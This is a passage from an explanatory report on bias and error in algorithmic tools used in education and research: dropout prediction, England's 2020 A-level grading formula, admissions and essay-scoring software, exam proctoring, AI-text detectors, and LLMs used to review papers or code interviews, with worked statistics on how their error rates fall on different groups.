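| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Based on prepublication findings, The Markup reported that DEWS had no effect on graduation rates for high-risk students. The September 2023 version of the study doesn't support a claim that firm. Its data are compatible with a worthwhile improvement of 5 points, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but also with no improvement or slight harm. The estimate covers only students near the cutoff, so it is weak evidence about a sixth grader with a score of 20.

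Experiments elsewhere give little reason to assume the larger effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial that began in 2014, in which about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states were randomly assigned to adopt an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but suspensions and low grade averages had not changed. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials compared having a system with not having one, so a weak result could come from poor predictions, poor help or staff who never had time to use the lists.

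Staff seem to matter a good deal to how schools use early warning systems. *Montana Early Warning System for dropout prevention* (Clausen and colleagues, 2026) found that use of Montana's system varied with factors outside the model. Schools used it more intensively where officials had a vision for it and thought it valuable, and where they shared the data more widely and put more emphasis on building relationships.

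### Helping schools instead of ranking students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained two models on about 160,000 eighth graders and tested them on another 40,000. The first used all the available data, including each student's test scores, attendance and race. The second used only facts about schools and districts, such as school size, average math scores and local income, so it gave students at the same school the same score. The table describes the 11% of students each model ranked most at risk.

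| | Model with individual data | Model with school and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Math and reading scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The individual model was more accurate, but the researchers argue that the difference hardly matters for targeting help. If tutoring raised every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, except where that chance was already close to 100%, then tutoring the 4,400 or so students on either list would produce about 220 extra graduates.

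This assumes that help adds the same number of points for everyone on the list. Tutoring might instead prevent one in eight dropouts and do nothing for the other students. The individual list contains about 1,716 students who would drop out without tutoring, and the school-based list about 1,408, so tutoring would prevent about 215 dropouts on the first list and 176 on the second, a 22% advantage for the individual model. That model could also do worse, if the students with the lowest scores are too far behind for tutoring to help. The regression discontinuity estimate can't settle this, because it covers only a narrow band of students at one cutoff.

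School-based targeting also needs no record of a child's race or suspensions, and it gives no child a personal label. It suits help that only a whole school can receive, such as smaller classes. Five high schools out of more than 500 account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and over 90% of their students qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, argues that using aggregate data where it is good enough can protect privacy, civil rights and fairness together.

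The main losers from school-based targeting would be struggling students at successful schools. About 10% of the test students were outside the school-based high-risk group even though the individual model predicted that they had less than a 90% chance of graduating. Their schools have fewer struggling students, so a counselor may notice them without a list, but this is untested. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against assuming that the approach would work in places less segregated by income than Wisconsin. Within the state, it would resemble the grants for struggling districts that the department wanted in 2011.

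On October 12, 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the DEWS dashboards and a related system that predicted college readiness. In a letter to districts, it called this a "pause" while it explored tools that would meet schools' current needs. In the withdrawal notice, still posted on its *WISEdash for Districts College and Career Readiness Early Warning System (CCREWS) Dashboards* page, the department tells districts to rely on local data and names no replacement.

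### England's A-level grades in 2020

Data about a school may be enough to decide where to send tutors, but England used such data to decide individual students' grades. A-levels are the exams that most English university applicants take at 18. When the government canceled them in 2020 because of COVID-19, Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject and to rank the students in that subject from strongest to weakest. A statistical formula, which did not involve machine learning, then set most of the grades.

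Ofqual's interim report on that summer's grades explains the calculation. For each school and subject, the formula predicted what share of students should get each grade:

predicted share = *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years, and *r* is the fraction of this year's students with earlier exam results on record. The terms *q* and *p* are the shares expected to get the grade among this year's students and the school's previous students, based on the national relationship between A-level results and earlier exam results.

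Suppose 10% of a school's history students usually got an A or better. This year's students did better in their earlier exams, so the national data predict that 24% of them will get an A or better, compared with 20% of their predecessors. If *r* is 0.9, the predicted share for the school is 10 + 0.9 × (24 − 20) = 13.6%, or four students in a class of 30. The four at the top of the teacher's ranking get an A or better, and the fifth gets a B, however good she is. Ofqual then adjusted grade boundaries to keep national results in line with earlier years.

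In a large class, the teachers' own grades had no effect, but their ranking of the students decided which student got which grade. The formula could correct for a teacher who was generous to everybody. If a teacher ranked a Black student too low out of prejudice, however, the formula kept the mistake.

The formula was unreliable for small classes, since the results of four past students are a poor guide to the next four. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades alone for classes of up to about five, and gave them some weight for classes of up to about 15. This was statistically sensible, but the teachers' grades were much higher. They would have given about 38% of entries an A or better, compared with about 25% in 2019. Students in small classes therefore benefited more from the higher grades, and private schools have more small classes.

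The share of entries with an A or better rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 points at comprehensives (state schools that don't select by ability) and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. The rises at private schools and comprehensives, which critics emphasised, were both roughly a tenth in relative terms, because private schools started from about 44% and comprehensives from about 20%. The small rise at the colleges is a clearer sign that class size mattered, because they often teach large groups.

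In its own equality analysis, Ofqual compared the gaps between groups in 2020 with those in earlier years and found no evidence that the formula had introduced bias by sex, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. The formula looked much worse in the same report's comparison with teachers' grades, where it lowered the share of entries with a C or better by 10.4 percentage points for the most disadvantaged students and 8.3 for the least disadvantaged.

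These results are compatible because they are based on different standards. If teachers were more optimistic about poorer students, or if more of those students were near the boundary for a C, a formula that restored the usual national results would downgrade those students more. But past results are a weak standard of fairness because they reflect whatever disadvantages poorer students already faced.

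Neither comparison could detect the individual errors that angered many students, because such errors can cancel out when averaged over all poor students or all girls. An exceptional student at a school with weak past results could lose a grade she would have earned, while a weak student at a strong school gained one. Ofqual also couldn't check individual grades against exam results, because nobody had sat the exams. It had tested the method on 2019 data, but teachers had not ranked those students, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks, which is more accurate than a teacher's ranking would be.

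The results came out on August 13. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' grades and about 2% were higher. Many students lost university places, and after four days of protests Ofqual gave every student the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. That removed the cap based on a school's past results, but it made grades depend on how optimistic each teacher had been.

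The formula kept national results stable, as Ofqual had designed it to do. But a student who needs a certain grade to enter medical school wants it to reflect her own work, and an accurate forecast of her school's results is the wrong evidence for that. In Wisconsin, an equally crude forecast could have brought a school more money without denying any student a place.

### Software that reads applications

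From 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a program called GRADE to help choose PhD students. Its developers, Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, trained a logistic regression model on the admissions committee's past decisions. The inputs included grades, test scores, the standing of the applicant's previous university and words in recommendation letters. Words such as "best" and "research" raised the predicted chance of admission, while words such as "good" and "class" lowered it.

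Reviewers saw GRADE's score for each application and could give less time to those that were very likely to succeed or fail. Waters and Miikkulainen reported that this cut the number of full reviews by 71% and the total reviewing time by at least 74%. People still made the decisions. The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, after public criticism, and said the program had become too difficult to maintain.

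GRADE's accuracy measured how often it agreed with the committee, so even a perfectly accurate program would have copied any bias in the committee's decisions. GRADE could also have made such bias harder to notice, because a reviewer who skims an application with a low score is unlikely to find evidence that the score is wrong. To check for this, the department could have given a random sample of applications a full review with the scores hidden.

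In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income and SAT scores* (2021), Alvero, Giebel and colleagues measured the topics and kinds of words in about 240,000 essays by 60,000 applicants to the University of California. The content of the essays was more strongly correlated with household income than SAT scores were, so judging applicants by their essays may not be fairer than judging them by test scores.

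If a university drops the SAT and has a model score essays, income may therefore still affect admissions through the essays. However, the correlation does not show that readers or models reward richer applicants. An essay about working evenings to help pay the rent also reveals income, and a reader might reasonably credit its author for earning good grades under those conditions. An auditor would have to check whether essays of similar quality get different scores when their topics suggest different incomes.

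Virginia Tech began using AI to score applicants' short essays in the 2025–26 admissions cycle. One person and one model score each essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. This should catch many of the model's odd mistakes, but not a bias that it shares with human readers. Because every essay gets both a human and a machine score, the university could easily compare the differences between them by applicants' income, race and first language.

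The closest thing to a published audit of such a tool is a research project, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023). Lira, Gardner and colleagues had people rate 3,131 short essays on extracurricular activities for seven qualities, including leadership and perseverance. They trained a language model on those ratings and applied it to over 300,000 more essays. The model matched human raters about equally well across demographic groups, and its scores had little relation to race or parents' education. The scores also helped slightly to predict who would graduate within six years.

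That is encouraging, but the applicants did not expect a machine to score their essays. Once applicants know that a model scores essays for perseverance, those whose families can pay for coaching will probably adapt first, so auditors would need to repeat the audit on each new year's essays.

The applicants most likely to graduate are also not necessarily those who would benefit most from a place. Suppose one applicant has a 90% chance of earning a degree at this university and an 88% chance elsewhere, while another has a 70% chance here and a 40% chance elsewhere. A model trained to predict graduation ranks the first applicant higher, although admission would raise the second applicant's chance of a degree by 30 percentage points and the first's by only two. The admissions lottery suggested earlier could help a university estimate these gains if the university also followed the applicants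 who lost.

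## Exam monitoring and detection of AI-written text

Exam monitoring software and detectors of AI-written text assess what a student has already done, whereas admissions software estimates how an applicant will do later. A flag from monitoring software or a detector can start a misconduct case, so the false positive rate matters most for these tools.

### How exam software watches students

Online exams offer more chances to cheat than exams in a hall, so universities need more proctors. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) describes software that takes over some of this work by analyzing faces, eye movements, sound and typing.

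Klum and Smetters (2022), in *Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring*, stress that finding a face and recognizing it are separate tasks. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face and where it is. If the software finds no face for long enough, it flags that part of the video. Face recognition converts the face to a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers from a reference photo, such as a student ID. If the two lists are close enough, the software accepts the student. Some programs run this check at login and again at random moments during the exam.

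Other software assesses behavior. *AI Cards* (2024) describes an illustrative system that measures head position, gaze direction and points on the face. It passes these measurements to a model trained to recognize suspicious behavior, which then alerts the instructor.

Each step of exam monitoring can fail for reasons unrelated to cheating. A camera needs contrast to pick out a face, so dark skin in a dark room and very light skin in harsh light are hard to detect. Hands, hair, masks and headwear can hide too much of the face. Noise in a shared home is also a problem. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) mentions a student who was flagged because the younger siblings she looked after during the pandemic were loud. Another student lost access to a test for using a zoom function, which was a disability accommodation. Looking away from the screen or making repetitive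 movements, as some autistic students do, can also set off flags.

Some students have struggled to get exam monitoring software to detect their faces. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes Areeb Khan, a law student with dark skin, who was rejected from a practice bar exam because of "poor lighting" even in his bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 158*, Amaya Ross, a Black student, spent 45 minutes changing her lights and position before a 30-minute quiz, and finally pointed a flashlight at her face. Such reports are evidence that the problem exists, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

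### Errors in identity checks

*Watching the watchers* (2022) tested face-api.js, the public, ready-made face recognition model used in Examplify, the program that rejected Khan. The researchers gave the model pairs of photos of the same person from four large collections, and it wrongly rejected an average of 11.5% of the pairs. At login, an error like this can keep a student out of the exam.

Whether Black people fared worse than white people depended on the photos. In one collection of uncontrolled photos, the model wrongly rejected 20% of pairs showing Black people and 13% of pairs showing white people. In another, the figures were 23% and 22%. In photos taken under more controlled conditions, the rate was lower for Black people (0.6%) than for white people (1.1%). A company that tested only on controlled photos could conclude that its software was accurate and fair, even though it would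 still wrongly reject some students taking exams in their bedrooms.

Loosening the threshold for a match reduces wrongful rejections, but the software then accepts more impostors. One of the other models in the study wrongly rejected only 2 to 4% of pairs showing the same person, but accepted 42 to 83% of pairs showing two different people.

### Flags by skin tone at one university

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022), from the University of Louisville, is the best-known audit of flags in real exams. The researchers collected the reports that Respondus Monitor produced for 357 students in four large science and technology courses in fall 2020. They sorted the students into three groups by skin tone, using photos from the start of the exam.

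| Average per exam | Darker (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Students with darker skin had 4.9 more flags than students with lighter skin. Most of this gap comes from face detection, as about 4.0 of the extra flags were for being missing from the frame. The software was also significantly more likely to give darker-skinned students a medium or high "priority score", which indicates whose video the instructor should review.

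Men and women had similar numbers of flags overall, but women with darker skin were 5.6 times as likely to be flagged as women with lighter skin. The researchers conclude that women with darker skin faced the greatest bias. That conclusion is based on 24 women and 17 men with darker skin, and the software detected the women's faces 78% of the time and the men's 81%. The evidence for a difference by skin tone is therefore much stronger than the evidence that women with darker skin fare worse than men with darker skin.

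A difference in flags would be fair if one group cheated more, so the researchers watched the 298 videos that were still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, none of them by Black students, and the rate did not differ significantly by skin tone, race or sex. The software had given eight of those 12 students a low priority score. An instructor who reviewed only the high-priority videos would have spent time on many honest students and missed most of the suspicious ones.

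The study has weaknesses. Two raters agreed on a student's exact skin tone only 47% of the time, so the researchers merged six categories into three. Extreme cases can also shift the average for a group of 41 students. One student with 57 flags, the highest count among the 12 suspicious videos, would raise the group's average by 1.4. But the statistical tests limited the effect of such cases by comparing ranks, and the differences were still significant.

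Lighting may explain part of the gap. Students with darker or medium skin more often had a light behind or beside them, although the difference was small. The study provides little evidence about income, because students with slow internet connections often had no video and so were missing from the data.

### The company's own test

Respondus tested its own software on 45,186 public videos in which 3,011 paid participants answered questions. Klum and Smetters report that the software wrongly flagged a face as missing in 92 videos, or 0.2%. The error rate was significantly higher for people with the darkest skin in dark videos, but not in normally lit ones. In a 2025 update, the company called fairness "a footnote rather than a headline" and reported that newer models made 18 errors on the same videos.

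The software did improve on these videos, so the Louisville figures probably overstate the problem in the current version. But 18 errors are too few to show that it treats groups equally, a limitation acknowledged in the update. If two equally large groups had 12 and 6 of the errors, one group's error rate would be twice the other's, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The videos are also easier for the software to process than exam footage. People answering questions on camera tend to face it, while students taking an exam look down at their notes, lean on their hands and stay in front of the webcam for an hour or more. Company staff decided which flags were errors and excluded very blurred videos, which may be the kind a student's cheap webcam would produce. Repeating the Louisville study with the 2025 software would provide more convincing evidence.

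### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took online exams in 2020–21 with Proctorio's monitoring software. The software repeatedly displayed "face not found" or "room too dark", and she took exams with a lamp shining in her face. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives opinions on discrimination. Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* notes that the institute cannot make binding decisions, impose fines or award damages.

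In December 2022, the Institute issued an interim ruling that Pocornie had presented enough facts for a presumption of discrimination. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), a translation of the Institute's press release, gives its reasons. Both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble, and academic research showed that face detection generally works worse on darker skin. She had no effective way to examine the software herself, so the Institute allowed her to rely on this general research.

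The university then had to show that the software had not discriminated. It first cited an outside study, commissioned by Proctorio, that reportedly found no discrimination, but the study was not public. It also cited its own log data, which did not adequately compare Pocornie with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

In October 2023, the Institute ruled that the university had not discriminated by using the software. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) quotes its finding that Pocornie had no more problems than other students, and that her problems had other causes, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses". The Institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

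The university did lose on its handling of the complaint, which took seven months. Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The Institute did not fault the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on information from Proctorio. The university apologized, and Proctorio ended their contract, citing the handling of the complaint, according to Proctorio's *Our commitment to our principles*.

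The ruling settles what the evidence showed about one student, but it is much weaker evidence that the software works equally well for everyone. Login records do not show what a student did to make the software recognize her, so the login of a student who needed a lamp could look normal. An audit would have to compare many students with dark skin to many others under similar lighting, and ask the students what adjustments they had made.

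### Headscarves and turbans

The clearest documented case involving religious dress concerns a check made by a person. In August 2020, aspiring barristers in England and Wales took their exams online through the testing company Pearson VUE. Hussain reports in *BPTC student ‘forced to defer’ exams* that Shaima Dallali, a Muslim student, learned she would have to move her headscarf to show her ears. She asked for a female proctor, but the regulator, the Bar Standards Board, could not guarantee one, and she postponed her exams until December. The Lawyer's *BSB promises review of exam fiasco after criticism intensifies* mentions complaints about demands to remove a headscarf or turban.

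The Board replied that candidates had a right to wear religious dress during the exam, and that the check applied to any head covering. It had expected the course providers to make other arrangements for students who objected. The same rule was far harder on a student who would not uncover in front of a man than on a student in a baseball cap. A fairness test of the software would not have found this problem, because the software did not cause it.

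Software may also make errors. Klum and Smetters list baseball caps, hoodies and burqas among the things that can prevent face detection, but give no error rate for people who wear them. The Louisville audit and *Watching the watchers* don't compare students with and without religious head coverings either. A company could make this comparison by recording volunteers who wear headscarves, turbans or no head covering under the same lighting, with enough people in each group to measure rare errors.

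### How detectors of AI-written text work

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and calculates the probability of each word given the words before it. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the perplexity is 3.2. If a writer chooses rarer words with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05, the perplexity is 14.1. LLMs tend to choose probable words, so a detector might flag every text with a perplexity below 8. Someone writing in a second language may also stick to common words and phrases, which makes their text more likely to be flagged. Other detectors learn from examples of human and AI-written text, and can also come to associate common wording with AI.

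In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth graders, all written by people. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

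Besides the writers' first language, the two sets of essays differed in the writers' ages, the tasks and the sources, and essays from one Chinese forum may not represent other non-native writers. The researchers partly addressed these problems by having ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made them sound more like a native speaker's, and more of the American essays after it simplified them.

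The result for the American essays is ambiguous because ChatGPT had edited them, so a flag was no longer clearly wrong. The result for the TOEFL essays is more persuasive, because the detectors classified them as human more often even though they now contained some AI-written text. An honest student could therefore have avoided a false accusation by having ChatGPT edit the essay. Students who did cheat could also avoid detection, since asking ChatGPT to rewrite its own admission essays in literary language cut detection rates from as high as 100% to at most 13%.

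These figures describe detectors from early 2023. The 61% also appears in Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), but in a chapter adapted from the earlier paper, so it is not a new test. Both detectors and LLMs have changed since 2023, so a university should not assume that its current detector has the same error rate, or that the gap has closed.

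A university can check a detector's false positive rate with essays that students submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because those essays almost certainly have human authors. If the detector flags none of 300 such essays by non-native speakers, its false positive rate for similar essays is probably below 1%. Comparing two groups takes more essays, about 2,300 from each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%. The university also can't use old essays to learn how the detector treats students who now use a grammar checker or translation software with permission.

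### How a small error rate produces many wrongful accusations

Suppose 10,000 students each submit one essay, and 1% of them cheat by having an LLM write it. A detector that catches 80% of the cheaters and wrongly flags 1% of the honest students would flag 80 cheaters and 99 honest students, so more than half of the students it flags would be honest.

Now suppose the false positive rate is 1% for native speakers of English but 5% for non-native speakers.

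| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Cheats with a flag | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Honest students with a flag | 79 of 7,920 | 99 of 1,980 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 55% | 86% |

Non-native speakers are a fifth of the students but receive 56% of the wrongful accusations. If cheating rose to 20% in both groups, only 8% of all flags would be wrong, but an honest non-native speaker would still be five times as likely to be accused as an honest native speaker.

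The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay a student submits. If errors were independent, a student who submitted 20 honest essays would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag with a false positive rate of 1%, and a 64% chance with a rate of 5%. In practice, a student's style changes little from one essay to the next, so the same few students may be flagged repeatedly, and a tutor could easily mistake the repeated flags for a pattern of cheating.

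### What human review can correct

Human review works best when the reviewer can see the mistake. If the software reports a missing face and the video shows the student at her desk, an instructor can dismiss the flag in seconds. A detector's result for an essay is much harder to check, because the text looks the same whether or not the student wrote it. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student about the essay's argument.

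Review after the exam also cannot give back the time a student lost while the software kept her out of the exam, or undo the stress of repeated warnings. If instructors watch only flagged videos, they will not find cheating that the software missed.

Reviewers can add their own bias. They must decide, for example, whether someone who looks away from the screen is thinking or reading hidden notes. Duolingo's *New research variability in proctors decision making* suggests that even trained, experienced proctors can disagree. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) found signs that proctors reported fewer violations by test-takers of similar nationality to their own than by others. Gender and age made no difference. Decisions based on AI signals seemed less prone to this bias than those based on human judgment alone, though the researchers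 call for more evidence. Removing the software would therefore not necessarily make monitoring fairer.

In the essay example, if reviewers cleared 90% of the false accusations in each group, about eight native speakers and ten non-native speakers would remain falsely accused. An honest non-native speaker would still face five times the risk of an honest native speaker. If reviewers cleared only 70% of the false accusations against non-native speakers, perhaps because unfamiliar phrasing made them suspicious, 30 would remain accused and their risk would be 15 times that of native speakers.

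Reviewers may also trust the software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. An audit limited to formal misconduct cases can miss the consequences, because it leaves out students whose instructors dealt with them informally. At Louisville, the software's reports served as supporting evidence in only three formal cheating cases and never as the main evidence. But instructors told Yoder-Himes and colleagues that they and others often relied on the flags to identify cheating and rarely reported those cases to the college.

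## Bias in AI used for research

Researchers use LLMs to review papers, to code interviews and other texts, and to stand in for survey respondents. A biased review can harm a paper's author, much as a biased mark harms a student. If the coding or the simulated answers are biased, the study reports something false about a group, which harms people in that group who may never find out.

### An audit of LLM reviewers

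The machine learning conference ICLR 2026 received 19,814 submissions and needed about 80,000 reviews (Alharbi, 2026, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*). Some reviewers now have an LLM draft part of their review. If they paste in the title page, the LLM also receives the authors' names and employers.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested the effect of that information with an identity-swap test. They took ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, and attributed each to a single invented author, using 40 names that suggested different genders and races. The author worked at Harvard, at Stanford, or at a less prestigious public university in the same state as one of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini acted as editor and reviewer in five separate prompts, which asked for two quality scores, review comments and two decisions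 on rejection. They ran every combination 50 times and added 500 anonymous runs per prompt, collecting 402,500 responses in total.

An AI model can sometimes identify a paper's author even when the name is removed. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers in a study by Howell and colleagues, probably because earlier versions of the papers had been in its training data. The researchers changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify who wrote them.

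The simulated reviewer recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when the prompt named an author than when the same paper was anonymous, a difference equal to a quarter of the overall rejection rate of 6.7%. The rate was 0.5 points higher for authors at low-prestige universities than for those at high-prestige ones, so on these figures even authors at low-prestige universities were rejected less often when named than when anonymous.

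The anonymous rate is the less certain of the two because it comes from only 50 runs per paper. If the model rejected all ten papers about equally often, a rate of around 8% in 500 runs would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points, which is larger than the fall. The margin would be smaller if a few papers accounted for most of the rejections.

Howell and colleagues ran many comparisons between subgroups and fields, so they applied Holm's correction, a slightly less strict alternative to Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest of *k* *p*-values with 0.05/*k*, the next smallest with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold.

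| Comparison | Effect | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Low prestige, editor's quality score | −1.0% | Significant in all three fields |
| Low prestige, reviewer's quality score | −0.6% | Significant only in the physical sciences |
| Low prestige, reviewer recommends rejection | +0.5 points | Not significant in any field |
| Extra penalty for women at low-prestige universities, reviewer's score | −0.6% | Significant |
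| Extra penalty for women at low-prestige universities, rejection | +1.6 points | Significant |
| Black authors at high-prestige universities, rejection | +1.2 points | Not significant |

The extra penalty for women is the difference between two gender gaps. If the model rejected women 0.8 points more often than men at low-prestige universities and 0.8 points less often at high-prestige ones, the extra penalty would be 1.6 points. The real gaps had those directions, but neither was significant on its own after correction. The result is therefore stronger evidence that prestige changes the effect of gender than that women at low-prestige universities fare worse than the men there.

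All ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few of the model's decisions were close. Given the editor prompt, the model rejected almost exactly 10% of papers under every condition, which would fit it rejecting the same paper nearly every time and the other nine almost never. Identity would probably matter more for borderline papers.

### Nine models and their unstated ratings

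In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine LLMs on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. They attributed each paper to authors at eight higher-ranked and eight lower-ranked universities and compared the ratings in pairs. All nine models favored the higher-ranked universities, though by very different amounts. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher-ranked university the better rating in 25% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7%, with ties in the rest. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%. Gender effects were smaller, and their direction varied between models.

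The preference for higher-ranked universities sometimes changed a decision. The model QwQ-32B would have accepted 21.4% of the rejected papers when they listed a higher-ranked university and 17.5% when they listed a lower-ranked one. Some reviews gave the affiliation as a reason. One by Gemini listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern that "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

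The lower-ranked universities included Lagos in Nigeria and Gondar in Ethiopia, and the authors' names matched the country, so this comparison mixes prestige with country and ethnicity. Howell and colleagues isolated prestige better by pairing universities in the same state.

For seven of the models, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated a token-level rating, which is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to a rating of 6 and 30% to a 7 for an author at a famous university, and 71% and 29% for an author elsewhere. It outputs the more probable rating, 6, both times, but the token-level ratings are 6.30 and 6.29, which counts as a win for the famous university.

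| Ministral 8B, accepted papers | Higher-ranked wins | Lower-ranked wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Token-level rating | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |

Most of the jump from 4.3% to 68.6%, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret as a strong hidden bias, comes from breaking ties. Excluding ties, the higher-ranked university won 74% of the comparisons on stated ratings and 72% on token-level ratings. The token-level figures show a consistent preference, but it could still be too small to affect an author.

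Alharbi found no effect of affiliation in two open-weight models that reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 papers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scores averaged 7.44 out of 10 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an invented minor one, and Pixtral-Large's averaged 7.13 and 7.08. These gaps are a little under 1% of the score, about the same as the penalty in Howell and colleagues' much larger audit, so the two results may be compatible.

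Both of Alharbi's models were poor reviewers. Without figures, they gave every category of paper an average score between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers gave clear rejects an average of 3.4 and clear accepts 6.8. The models also missed 88% of the errors that Alharbi had planted in the papers. A model that hardly distinguishes good papers from bad ones may treat authors equally and still be useless for choosing between papers.

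### Bias among human reviewers

People also favor prestigious authors. Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions.

In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) examined decisions at ICLR from 2019 to 2025. Reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, and an area chair decides the borderline cases. Among 10,416 borderline papers, those without an author from a top-25 institution had acceptance rates 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than others with the same reviewer scores. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint had already revealed the authors and 0.2 points when none had.

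Chairs might have noticed strengths that the scores missed, so Ibrahim and colleagues also followed the papers after the decision. If chairs had demanded more from authors at less prestigious institutions, the papers they accepted from those authors should have done better later, for example by collecting more citations. None of 27 such tests supported this after correction. The chairs may instead have treated a famous employer as a sign of quality. If that sign is accurate on average, later citations won't show that chairs used it, but using it still disadvantages a good paper from a little-known university.

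Studies of gender bias have produced conflicting findings. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an audit of 145 journals that found no comparable penalty for women. They also cite a study of economics papers which found that those by women received about a quarter more citations than similar papers by men that referees had rated equally, which suggests that referees held women to a higher standard. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) reports no substantive gender bias in experts' scores for published papers.

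The LLM's 0.5-point prestige gap in rejections is not comparable to the similar-looking human gap at ICLR, because the LLM judged identical copies of ten strong papers, while the chairs judged different papers near the borderline. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to give people and LLMs the same manuscripts.

A journal could run an identity-swap test of its own tool on borderline submissions. None of the three LLM audits tested religion or family income separately. To test religion, the journal could swap an Islamic or Catholic university for a secular one of similar rank in the same country.

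### How coding errors create false differences

Researchers who code interviews usually want to compare groups, for example to see whether refugees and their neighbors have different hopes for their children. An LLM can code thousands of passages quickly, and the researcher may check its accuracy on a sample. The invented figures below show why high accuracy is not enough. In both groups, a fifth of the passages really mention a hope that the child will go to university.

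| | Hosts | Refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Really mention the hope | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, found by the LLM | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| Wrongly added by the LLM | 600 | 100 |
| LLM's total | 2,500 (25%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Accuracy | 93% | 93% |

The LLM is equally accurate in both groups, but its errors mostly add the theme for hosts and miss it for refugees. This creates a 10-point gap between the groups where none exists. The gap's 95% confidence interval is only about ±1.1 points if the passages are independent, so the researcher would be very confident in a false conclusion. Collecting more interviews would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

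Coding errors distort a comparison between two groups less when they are equally common in both. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain that random errors make real relationships look weaker. If an LLM finds 90% of the passages with a theme and wrongly codes 5% of the others, groups with the theme in 40% and 20% of their passages will appear to have it in 39% and 22%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17 but keeps its direction.

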